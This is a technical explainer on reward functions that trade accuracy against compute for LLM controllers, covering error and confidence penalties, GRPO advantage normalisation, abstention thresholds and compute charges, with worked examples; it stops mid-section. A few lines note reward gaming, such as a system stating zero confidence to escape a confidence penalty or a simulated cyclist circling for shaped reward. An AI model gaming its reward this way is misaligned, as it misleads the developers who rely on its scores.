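# Rewards that trade accuracy against compute, with penalties for confident errors

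## The decision, the reward and how training uses it

A language model can spend different amounts of computation on the same question. It can reply at once, write pages of reasoning first, generate several answers and take a vote, hand the question to a larger and more expensive model, or decline to answer. A controller is the trained policy that chooses among these options. It may be a small separate network or the language model itself. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The controller tries its options on many questions, a program scores each outcome with a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring choices more likely. Developers use the reward to set how much an error matters compared with a refusal or a longer wait.

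Suppose, for example, that a small model is working out how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 5 nor 7. It has written 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and has a draft answer of 658, with a stated confidence of 80%. The right answer is 686. The draft subtracts the 199 multiples of 5 and the 142 multiples of 7 from 999, so it subtracts the 28 multiples of 35 twice. The controller cannot detect this error. It can answer 658 now, let the model think longer, escalate to a stronger model, or abstain.

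This four-way controller is an illustration, and real ones tend to have fewer choices. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model*, trained a four-layer network that either stops or requests one, two or four more sampled answers, and then returns the majority answer. In *MetaCtrl* (2026), a language model reads each new reasoning step of a second, frozen model and chooses whether that model should continue, speed up, skip redundant work or conclude. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, describe a cascade, which passes a question up a chain of models until one model's confidence is high enough to answer, and a router, which picks one model directly or abstains.

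### The reward

In words, the general reward pays 1 for a correct answer, deducts a fixed amount for a wrong one, deducts more if the system stated the wrong answer confidently, and charges for computation. In symbols:

R = C − λW − h(q)W − μK

C is 1 if the answer is correct, W is 1 if it is wrong, and each is 0 otherwise. Both are 0 when the controller abstains. λ is the fixed penalty for a wrong answer, q is the system's confidence, and h(q) is some function that increases with q. K is the amount of computation used, and μ is the penalty per unit of computation.

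Suppose λ = 1, h(q) = q² and μ = 0.05 per thousand tokens, and suppose a call to the stronger model costs as much as 4,000 tokens of the small one. The four choices could then end like this:

| Choice | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 658, wrong, q = 0.8, 200 tokens | −1 − 0.64 − 0.01 = −1.65 |
| Think longer | 686, correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Escalate | 686, correct, equivalent of 4,200 tokens | 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 |
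| Abstain | no answer, 200 tokens | 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 |

At a stated confidence of 0.2, the same wrong answer would have incurred a penalty of 1.05 instead of 1.65. But if a term only penalizes confidence in errors, a system does best under it by always stating zero confidence. Working designs therefore also reward confidence in correct answers, using what statisticians call proper scoring rules. Some also give the correct answer its own weight, α, alongside a confidence score with weight 1. The balancing constants are λ, μ and α.

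The controller has to choose before anyone knows the outcome, so its choice depends on the expected reward. If p is the true chance that the draft is correct, the expected reward for answering now is p − (1 − p)(λ + h(q)) − μK. Many published rewards include only some of these terms. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the common three-valued form, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer, a neutral one for abstaining and −λ for an error. Under this form, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once p exceeds a threshold that depends only on λ.

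Zellinger and Thomson express the reward in dollars. It is minus the sum of the processing cost, a price for each second of delay, a price for an error and a price for an abstention. The price of an error is the amount at which the user would be indifferent between paying and suffering the error. A correct answer adds nothing to the reward. Shifting and rescaling this reward gives the form with λ. If an error costs $10 and an abstention $2, adding 2 to every outcome and dividing by 2 gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for an error, so λ is 4, and each dollar of computation lowers the reward by 0.5.

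### What counts as compute

Compute is usually measured in tokens. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, list accuracy and the number of generated tokens as the two primary measures. They call reducing delay the essential goal in real applications, but delay depends on the hardware, the serving software and the size of the model, and most of the work they survey leaves it out.

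A method that uses fewer tokens can take much longer. Dai and colleagues penalize both tokens and delay, with one penalty per sampled answer and another per round of sampling, since a system can draw the answers within a round in parallel. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three sets of competition problems, a plain vote over 32 answers took 32 samples and one round. An older adaptive method that draws one answer at a time averaged 15.3 samples and therefore 15.3 rounds. The trained controller used 10.9 samples in 2.8 rounds. Accuracy was nearly the same (54.8%, 54.8% and 54.6%, respectively), so which method is best depends on the size of the penalty per round relative to the penalty per sample.

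When a system uses several models, their token counts aren't comparable, so money is the natural unit of cost. A cascade's cost includes every model it tries, while a router's includes its own decision and the one model it selects. The total should also include any calls the controller makes. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026), in which controllers raised a software agent's cost without raising its success rate, counts the provider-reported dollar cost of every call to the controller and the reasoning model, but not the cost of the machine where the agent runs its commands.

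### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second prompt that requests a whole number from 0 to 100. Confidence can also be measured by the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) collected both kinds of confidence on multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain so that the option could not affect the ratings.

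Agreement between samples is a third source, and the only one that Dai and colleagues use. Their controller's inputs are how often each of the five most frequent answers has come up, the number of samples drawn so far, and how spread out the answers are. These inputs require no access to the model's internals. However, a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer, and the reward doesn't correct this, because it counts an answer as "correct" when it matches the majority vote at the full budget, whatever the true answer is. On problems from the HMMT 2025 competition, the 32-sample vote of the 4-billion-parameter model was right 33.6% of the time, so a controller that reproduced that vote perfectly would still be wrong on about two problems in three.

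Developers can also train a probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer will be correct. The system in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) updates its estimate of the reward it can still expect while it generates an answer, and abstains when the estimate drops below a threshold. A controller that chooses between answering and thinking longer must estimate how much more thinking would help, as well as how likely the draft is to be correct, since a hard question may stay hard after ten thousand tokens. *When to Think Deeply* (2026) runs a fast and a slow version of the model on every training problem. The controller then learns to predict how much the slow answer gains, how many tokens it uses, and whether the fast answer fails where the slow one succeeds.

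Confidence from any source is useful only to the extent that it tracks p. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. A calibrated system is right on 80 of every 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence. In the example, if p is 0.8, answering 658 at once has an expected reward of 0.46. If p is only 0.4 while the stated confidence stays at 0.8, the expected reward is −0.59 and abstaining is clearly better. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that is right on half of all questions and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a controller choose which questions to answer.

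Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers rather than declines. A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 540 right has a coverage of 60% and an accuracy of 90% on what it answered. Either figure can look good while the other is poor, so they should be reported together. Measuring coverage also requires deciding what counts as declining, which is not trivial in free text. The calibration study above used another language model to label each response as an answer, an abstention or a claim that the question is unanswerable.

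### From reward to update

When the language model is itself the controller, every choice is a string of tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) give the standard set-up in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. With an outcome reward, any nonzero reward comes at the last token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the expected reward.

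In policy-gradient methods, the model samples a response, the program scores it, and the update shifts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of that response in proportion to its score. Using the raw score works but is noisy, because if every score is positive, the update pushes up the log-probability of every sampled response, including the poor ones. So the training code first subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the typical score on that question. The result is called the advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that any baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged and reduces its variance.

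Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick call the workhorse of current training on automatically checkable problems, gets its baseline by sampling a group of responses to the same question. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token of the response receives it, sound steps and faulty ones alike.

Suppose the controller samples four attempts at the divisibility question, and they are the four rows of the earlier table. The rewards are −1.65, 0.95, 0.79 and −0.01, with a mean of 0.02. The deviations from the mean are −1.67, 0.93, 0.77 and −0.03, their squares average 1.06, and the standard deviation is 1.03. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the advantages in the second column below. The two remaining columns show the advantages after a change to the reward.

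| Attempt | Advantage | All rewards × 10 | Only μ × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now (wrong) | −1.62 | −1.62 | −1.30 |
| Think longer (correct) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| Escalate (correct) | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.56 |
| Abstain | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.59 |

Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels. *ViRA* (2026) states the general result that a group's advantages stay the same when all its rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked this on stored groups of responses under four such transformations and found no systematic change in the training coefficients. Raising one term alone does affect training, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) stresses, so the constants matter through their sizes relative to one another. If μ is ten times higher, for example, calling the stronger model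 subtracts more reward than a correct answer adds, and training pushes against escalating and towards abstaining.

If every attempt ends in an answer and the reward contains only correctness, the error penalty λ has no effect under GRPO. Multiplying rewards of 1 and 0 by 1 + λ and then subtracting λ gives 1 and −λ, and the normalisation undoes both steps. The penalty begins to matter when some attempts in the group abstain, or when the reward includes another term that it can outweigh, such as a compute penalty.

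### When every answer is wrong

With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the rewards in a group whose answers are all wrong or all right have a standard deviation of zero, and the model learns nothing from it. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. From the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent.

When every answer in a group is wrong, a compute penalty still produces a training signal if the answers differ in length. With λ = 1, μ = 0.05 per thousand tokens and no confidence term, three wrong answers of 400 tokens each receive a reward of −1.020, and a fourth of 500 tokens receives −1.025. The standard deviation is about 0.0022, and dividing by it turns the difference of 0.005 into advantages of 0.58 for each shorter answer and −1.73 for the longer one. The longer answer's advantage is slightly larger in magnitude than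 that of the confident error in the mixed group above, where rewards differed by up to 2.6.

The size of μ has cancelled out. In general, *ViRA* shows, if N responses differ only in that one uses slightly more compute, that response receives an advantage of −√(N−1), however small the difference. For N = 12 this is −3.32, whereas a wrong answer in a group where half are correct receives −1. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) derives the same cancellation for two wrong answers of different lengths, and notes that a length penalty applied only to correct answers would give both an advantage of zero. According to *APR* (2026), the penalty coefficient also cancels in all-correct groups, as long as the spread in rewards is well above the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the four-answer example, a constant of 0.0001 would only change −1.73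 to −1.66.

The effect can be even larger when the code counts each step an agent takes as a separate member of the group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied multi-step agents trained this way, with up to 200 members in a group, and measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. With a group of four whole trajectories, the magnitude could not have exceeded 1.73. A term that makes up little of the total reward can therefore still dominate the update.

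Dropping the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, keeps small differences small, so the longer wrong answer would get −0.004. The division also has an effect unrelated to compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it raises the advantages on questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With the division, a single correct answer among eight receives an advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer in an even split receives 1.

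### Terms that move the optimum

Engineers often call any extra reward term "shaping". In the strict sense, shaping means adding rewards that guide learning without changing the best policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the form these rewards must take. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns each state a number, called its potential, and γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added term may make a worse policy look best.

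Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a cyclist who loses 1 for every step and gains 100 at the goal. A designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one back now yields 2 − 1 = 1, and the cyclist can repeat this forever. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, trained on a reward of this kind, rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the designer instead adds the change in a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, the step back loses a further 3. The round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything, so the cyclist gains nothing by circling. With γ = 1, the added terms along any path sum to the final potential minus the starting one, which is the same for every route to the goal.

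A compute charge can almost be written as potential-based shaping. If the potential is −μ times the number of tokens written so far, each new token costs μ. But the theorem requires the potential to return to a fixed value when the episode ends, so the last step would refund the entire charge. A real compute charge is not refunded, so long and short routes to the same answer end with different total rewards, and the best policy shifts towards the short ones. The error penalty also shifts the best policy, by changing which questions are worth answering.

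Both shifts are deliberate. *Length Value Model* (2026) argues that a direct length penalty changes what the policy has to optimise, whereas a potential built from predicted length only redistributes the signal among the tokens. *SHAPE* (2026) modifies the potential-based form, arguing that the original objective ignores how much computation is used and so favours wordy reasoning. It discounts long segments of reasoning more heavily, which gives up the guarantee of Ng and colleagues. It proves a weaker result instead, that a correct solution of any length still receives a higher total reward than an incorrect one.

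## What the best controller does for given constants

An ideal controller always picks the option with the highest expected reward, based on the true chance p that its draft is correct and on how each further computation could change p. If it behaves badly, the cause is the constants rather than the training. Trained controllers can miss this optimum, for example by always abstaining, but the optimum shows what the constants would produce if training worked. To keep the algebra simple, the confidence term h(q) is zero throughout.

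### When to answer

Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which is the same as p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. The compute price μ does not appear in it because the controller has already used compute on the draft and cannot get it back by abstaining. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train language models with this three-valued reward in *Honesty over Accuracy* and give the same threshold. They suggest a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99.

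The table adds an invented set of 1,000 questions. The controller's drafts have a p of 0.95, 0.85, 0.6 or 0.3, with 250 questions at each value.

| λ | Answer threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 750 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 500 | 90% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 250 | 95% |

With no error penalty, the controller never abstains, because even a poor guess has some chance of scoring 1. Raising λ from 1 to 4 makes it abstain on the 250 questions where p is 0.6. This removes 100 errors but also 150 correct answers, so it is an improvement only if an error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

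This threshold is a version of Chow's rule, which comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The rule is usually stated in terms of losses. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the system should reject when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c. Under the reward here, an abstention earns 1 less than a correct answer, and an error earns 1 + λ less. Dividing these losses by 1 + λ gives c = 1/(1 + λ), so 1 − c is λ/(1 + λ).

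Some developers would rather set a target than choose a penalty for errors. They might require 90% accuracy on the questions answered, or a coverage of at least 50%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that under either kind of target the best policy still answers above some threshold and abstains below it. In the example, both targets lead to the λ = 4 policy. With other targets, the controller may have to randomise at the threshold. To reach exactly 85% accuracy, it would answer the 500 easiest questions plus a random 100 of the 250 where p is 0.6.

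*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A perfect controller has no such errors, but a trained one that is overconfident about geometry, for example, would need a higher threshold on geometry problems.

### When to call a stronger model

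Suppose a weaker model's draft is correct with probability 0.6. A stronger model would be correct with probability 0.9, but calling it subtracts 0.55 from the reward. The expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4λ for keeping the draft and 0.9 − 0.1λ − 0.55 for calling the stronger model.

| λ | Cheap guess | Escalate | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | Cheap guess |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | Escalate |
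| 4 | −1.00 | −0.05 | 0 | Abstain |

Calling the stronger model raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.3. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses λ, so the call adds 0.3(1 + λ) to the expected reward compared with guessing without it. This gain exceeds the 0.55 deducted for the call once λ is above 0.83. But a larger λ also increases the penalty for the stronger model's remaining errors, and above 3.5 the controller does better by abstaining. If the deduction were more than 0.75, escalating would not be the best choice at any value of λ.

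At λ = 4, the strong model's accuracy of 0.9 is above the answer threshold of 0.8, so a controller that already had the strong model's answer would give it. But escalating to get that answer is slightly worse than abstaining. At the earlier prices that gave λ = 4, $10 for an error and $2 for an abstention, the charge of 0.55 is $1.10, and the strong model's errors cost another $1.00 on average. Escalating therefore costs $2.10, and abstaining costs $2.00.

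The calculation assumes that the controller must give whatever answer the strong model returns. Suppose instead that the controller can decline to answer and that the strong model's confidence is informative. The model is certain and correct on four questions in five and has an even chance of being correct on the fifth, so its overall accuracy is still 0.9. At λ = 4, the controller can give the certain answers and decline the others, which earns 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25 and makes escalation the best choice. A router that estimates only each model's average accuracy would miss this advantage of escalating.

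### What more thinking is worth

The value of computation is the expected value after computing, minus the value of acting now, minus the charge. If the only alternative to giving the candidate answer is abstaining, the value of acting now is the larger of p − λ(1 − p) and 0.

Suppose a controller has a draft with p = 0.6 and can run a check on it. The check has a 0.6 probability of a good result, which raises p to 0.9, and a 0.4 probability of a bad one, which lowers p to 0.15. The expected value of p after the check is still 0.6, as it must be if the first estimate was right. At λ = 1, answering at once is worth 0.20. After a good result, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and after a bad one the controller abstains and gets 0. The expected value after the check is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the check is worth 0.28 before the charge.

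| λ | Value now | Expected value after the check | Value of the check before the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0 the check has no value, because the controller would answer whatever the result. For moderate penalties, the check helps by stopping the controller from giving an answer that is probably wrong, and its value grows with λ. The value peaks at λ = 1.5, where the answer threshold is 0.6 and answering without the check is exactly as good as abstaining. Above that, the controller would abstain without the check, so the check helps only by raising the draft's p enough to justify answering. This benefit shrinks as λ grows, because a draft with p = 0.9 is still wrong one time in ten. At λ = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so answering after a good result is no better than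 abstaining.

As the error penalty λ rises, the controller first uses more compute and then none. If running the check reduces the reward by 0.25, it is worth running only when λ is between about 0.9 and 4.8. Raising λ from 4 to 9 to make a system more careful would therefore make it decline this question without checking.

The decline to zero depends on the check being fallible. A check that showed for certain whether the draft was correct, such as a formal proof, would be worth 0.4λ up to λ = 1.5 and 0.6 at every higher penalty. The decline also depends on the question. For a draft with p = 0.85, a check might raise p to 0.95 with probability 0.8 or lower it to 0.45 with probability 0.2. That check is worth 0.02 at λ = 1 and 0.40 at λ = 9. A high penalty thus moves computation away from drafts with a middling chance of being correct and towards drafts that are already likely to be correct.

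*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives a general formal treatment of the value of a computation. Before subtracting the charge for compute, this value is never negative, because the controller can always ignore the result. When the final decision is either right or wrong, a computation has value only if it can improve that decision. Value therefore differs from information. For example, the check on the first draft removes 0.446 bits of uncertainty at every λ, including 0 and 9, where it has no value. Tuisov proves that the two are equal if the system's final output is a probability and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For other losses, choosing the most informative computation can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value.

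Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, measured how longer reasoning interacts with the error penalty. They scored answers at λ = 0, 1 and 20, which they call Exam, Jeopardy and High-Stakes odds. The models DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B worked on 30 competition mathematics problems with budgets of 500 to 8,000 tokens, and the system withheld answers whose confidence fell below a cut-off. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, average confidence in correct answers rose with the budget, even as the model found more of them. With a high cut-off, more thinking mainly increased the number of questions answered, and accuracy on those questions sometimes fell as the number grew.

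At λ = 1, a cut-off of 0.95 did far better than answering everything. A perfect controller would have used 0.5, but Jurayj and colleagues took confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which need not match p. They do not claim 0.95 is the best cut-off, and the test is small. Their score measures the benefit of thinking without subtracting anything for the compute used.

### Deciding when to stop

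A controller can usually run more than one computation, and the result of the first affects whether a second is worthwhile. Let V(s) be the best expected reward still available in state s, which includes the draft and everything the controller has learned about it. Then

V(s) = max{0, p − λ(1 − p), the largest of E[V(s′)] − charge},

where s′ is the state after a computation and the last term considers every computation available. The first two terms are the values of abstaining and of answering. Tuisov writes the same equation with losses in place of rewards, and shows that it is optimal to stop exactly when no computation has a positive net value, counting the later computations it makes possible.

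Solving this equation is often as hard as the original problem, so a common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that whenever this one-step rule chooses to compute, the optimal policy does too, but they show that the rule tends to stop too early. Suppose λ = 4 and p = 0.6, and a weak check passes two thirds of correct drafts and one third of wrong ones. One pass raises p to 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8, so a single check never changes the decision and the one-step rule gives it no value. Two passes raise p to 0.86. If the controller runs the second check only when the first one passes, it answers 31% of the time and gains an average of 0.089 before the deduction for checks, using an average of 1.53 checks. Starting is therefore worthwhile as long as the reward deducted per check is less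 than about 0.058.

They also prove that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the reward deducted for each computation. For the draft with p = 0.6 at λ = 4, a controller that learned for certain whether the draft was correct would earn 0.6 on average, compared with 0 if it stopped now. If each thousand tokens counts as one computation and μ = 0.05 per thousand tokens, the optimal policy uses at most 12,000 tokens on average. The limit is 8,000 at λ = 1, rises to 12,000 at λ = 1.5, and stays there for any larger λ.

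Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the question of when to stop gathering evidence to a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met at the US government's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. That problem led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses by taking one observation at a time. After each observation, the statistician updates the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, and stops when the ratio passes an upper or a lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

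Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) treated the general case in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, with a penalty for taking the wrong action, corresponding to λ, and a penalty for sampling, corresponding to μ. In a controller's version of the test, the controller answers at the upper limit, abstains at the lower limit, and continues computing between the two.

Hay and colleagues give an example modelled on Wald's test. One option succeeds half the time. A second succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the decision maker can simulate it, but each simulation reduces the reward. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the second option is better, and each failure halves them. If the reduction is small enough, the best policy is to simulate until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, when the odds are four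 to one for or against the second option. The two counts can become equal again any number of times, so the number of simulations has no fixed maximum, although very long runs are very unlikely.

### From metareasoning to a training reward

Artificial intelligence researchers applied the same reasoning to a program's own computations. Hay and colleagues trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson extended the theory of the value of information to computation and I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea for controlling search in chess. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defines an "expected value of computation" and applies it to a high-stakes medical problem. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published work that explicitly modelled the results of each computation and used the model to control search in Othello.

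Their theory, rational metareasoning, provides the standard definition of the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states it as the expected improvement in decision quality from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the optimal sequence of computations. Psychologists later used the theory to model how people choose strategies, plan, and decide when to give up trying to remember something, as Oh and Gobet (2025) describe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*.

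De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the definition into a training reward. For a question x, its correct answer y and a chain of reasoning z, the reward is

R = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z).

π is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, with or without the reasoning, l(z) is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ is a compute price, which they set to 0.1. If a chain raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the first two terms come to 1.39, which covers the charge for about 14 tokens. The reward has no error penalty and no option to abstain. Its benefit term is logarithmic, so it pays for making the correct answer more probable even when the model's final answer stays the same. A chain that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 earns 2.3, more than the chain in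 the example, although the model would still usually be wrong.

The training method samples four chains for each question, discards those whose reward is below the average of the four, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The reward includes the term log π(y | x), which represents the value of answering without thinking, but this term is the same for all four chains and cancels when the method subtracts the average. The method therefore compares chains only with one another and does not test whether reasoning is better than answering at once, unless one of the sampled chains is almost empty. This also explains how 150-token chains can persist even though the formula gives them a penalty of 15.

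De Sabbata and colleagues trained two of Meta's base models on 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the results with those of STaR, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning chains that led to correct answers.

| Model | Method | Rescaled accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rational Metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
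| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rational Metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

On two models, the new reward cut output by 23% and 32% relative to STaR, and by 35% and 42% relative to prompting the untrained model with worked examples. The abstract claims savings of 23–45% on three models, but the main results cover only these two. The accuracy gains over STaR are within the margins of error.

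De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether their method saved more tokens on easy questions than on hard ones. They called a question easy if the base model could answer it without reasoning, and hard otherwise. On the smaller model, their method used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% for STaR. On the larger model, the figure was 36% for both methods, so the new reward shortened the reasoning without making it more selective than STaR's. On MMLU-CF, a set of multiple-choice questions that neither method had trained on, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens with their method than with STaR. Its accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 40.2% for STaR, a difference within the margins of error.

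## Ways of charging for compute and what each rewards

The general reward deducts μK from every outcome, whether the answer is right or wrong. Many published rewards charge for compute in other ways, and the form of the charge affects which questions a model will think about. To isolate that effect, this section sets the error penalty λ to zero unless stated otherwise, and assumes the model cannot abstain.

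### Charging every answer or only correct ones

With a charge on every answer, the reward is

R = C − μK

A correct answer earns 1 − μK and a wrong one earns −μK. With a correct-only charge, the reward is

R = C(1 − μK)

A correct answer earns the same as before, but a wrong one earns 0 however much compute the model spent on it.

Suppose a model can guess at no charge or think at full length for a charge of 0.3. On a hard question, thinking raises the success probability p from 0.05 to 0.25. On an easier question, it raises p from 0.80 to 0.95. The expected rewards are:

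| Question | Charge applies to | Guess | Think | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Every answer | 0.05 | 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 | Guess |
| Hard | Correct answers only | 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 | Think |
| Easier | Every answer | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | Guess |
| Easier | Correct answers only | 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 | Guess |

On the hard question, thinking adds 0.20 to the chance of success, which is less than the full charge of 0.30, so thinking isn't worthwhile under that charge. It is worthwhile under the correct-only charge, which applies to a quarter of the attempts and so averages 0.075. On the easier question, thinking adds only 0.15, while the correct-only charge applies to 95% of the attempts and averages 0.285. The model therefore does better by guessing under both forms, although guessing is wrong four times as often as thinking.

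If thinking raises the success probability from p₀ to p₁ for a charge of c, a model charged for every answer should think when p₁ − p₀ > c. A model charged only for correct answers should think when p₁ − p₀ > c·p₁, or equivalently when p₁/p₀ > 1/(1 − c). With c = 0.3, thinking has to multiply the chance of success by more than about 1.43 under the correct-only charge. If a guess has a 0.05 chance of being right, thinking only needs to raise that to about 0.071, but a chance of 0.80 would have to rise to 1.14, which is impossible. When a guess is right more than 70% of the time, thinking lowers the expected reward under either charge, even if it always leads to the right answer.

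To make the model think on the easier question, a developer could cut the charge to below 0.15 if it applies to every answer, or below about 0.158 if it applies only to correct ones. Adding an error penalty also encourages thinking, just as it encourages calling a stronger model. With a penalty of λ = 1, the benefit of thinking doubles to 0.30, which equals the charge if it applies to every answer and slightly exceeds the average charge if it applies only to correct ones.

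If the charge reflects a real expense, charging for every answer leads to the better decision. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to the system's owner and thinking about a question costs $0.30. Thinking about 100 questions like the hard one costs $30 and produces 20 more correct answers, so the owner loses $10. A correct-only charge leaves out three quarters of that $30. It also does not reward the model for stopping early when it is going to fail, and failed attempts can be long. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the model's wrong answers averaged 736 reasoning steps and its correct ones 245.

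The argument for charging for compute only when the answer is correct is that a model has to attempt hard questions at length before it can learn to solve them, and a charge on failed attempts discourages this. Charging for failures also makes a short wrong answer score higher than a long wrong one, which can lead to collapse.

### Multiplying success by a cost factor

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that can answer a question itself or call outside models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Their reward is success, 1 or 0, multiplied by (K − λC), where K is a fixed bonus, C is the total cost of the calls and λ is the price of that cost. In the symbols used here, with B for the bonus, this becomes

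R = C(B − μK)

Dividing by B gives C(1 − (μ/B)K), so this is a correct-only charge with a compute weight of μ/B. A failure earns 0 whatever the calls cost. B/μ should exceed the cost of any route the router might need, since a correct answer that cost more than B/μ would score below a failure.

Qian and colleagues trained three routers, with prices of 1, 2 and 3. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, the router with a price of 2 got 83% right. GPT-5, used as the router without training, got 84% at about nine times the cost. GPT-5-nano, also untrained in this role, got 82% on Olympiad Bench, 94% on MATH-500 and 77% on AIME 2024, compared with the trained router's 83%, 94% and 74%, and cost about 60% as much on each. The trained router was more accurate than GPT-5-nano on some other sets, such as AMC-23 (92% against 87%), but also cost more there. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult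 science questions, sending every question straight to GPT-5-mini got 77% right, compared with the trained router's 72%, at about the same cost.

Raising the cost penalty did not reliably reduce the router's spending. On AIME 2024, the average cost per question was 0.0091 at a penalty of 1, 0.0068 at 2 and 0.0100 at 3. Qian and colleagues suggest that extreme penalties hurt accuracy, and that training then changes spending unpredictably to recover it. They also report that the router learned simply to choose one model and format its response, rather than to switch models in response to intermediate results.

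### Arora and Zanette's relative charge

Length is easier to compare within a question than between questions. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, therefore use a correct-only charge based on relative length:

R = C(1 − μF)

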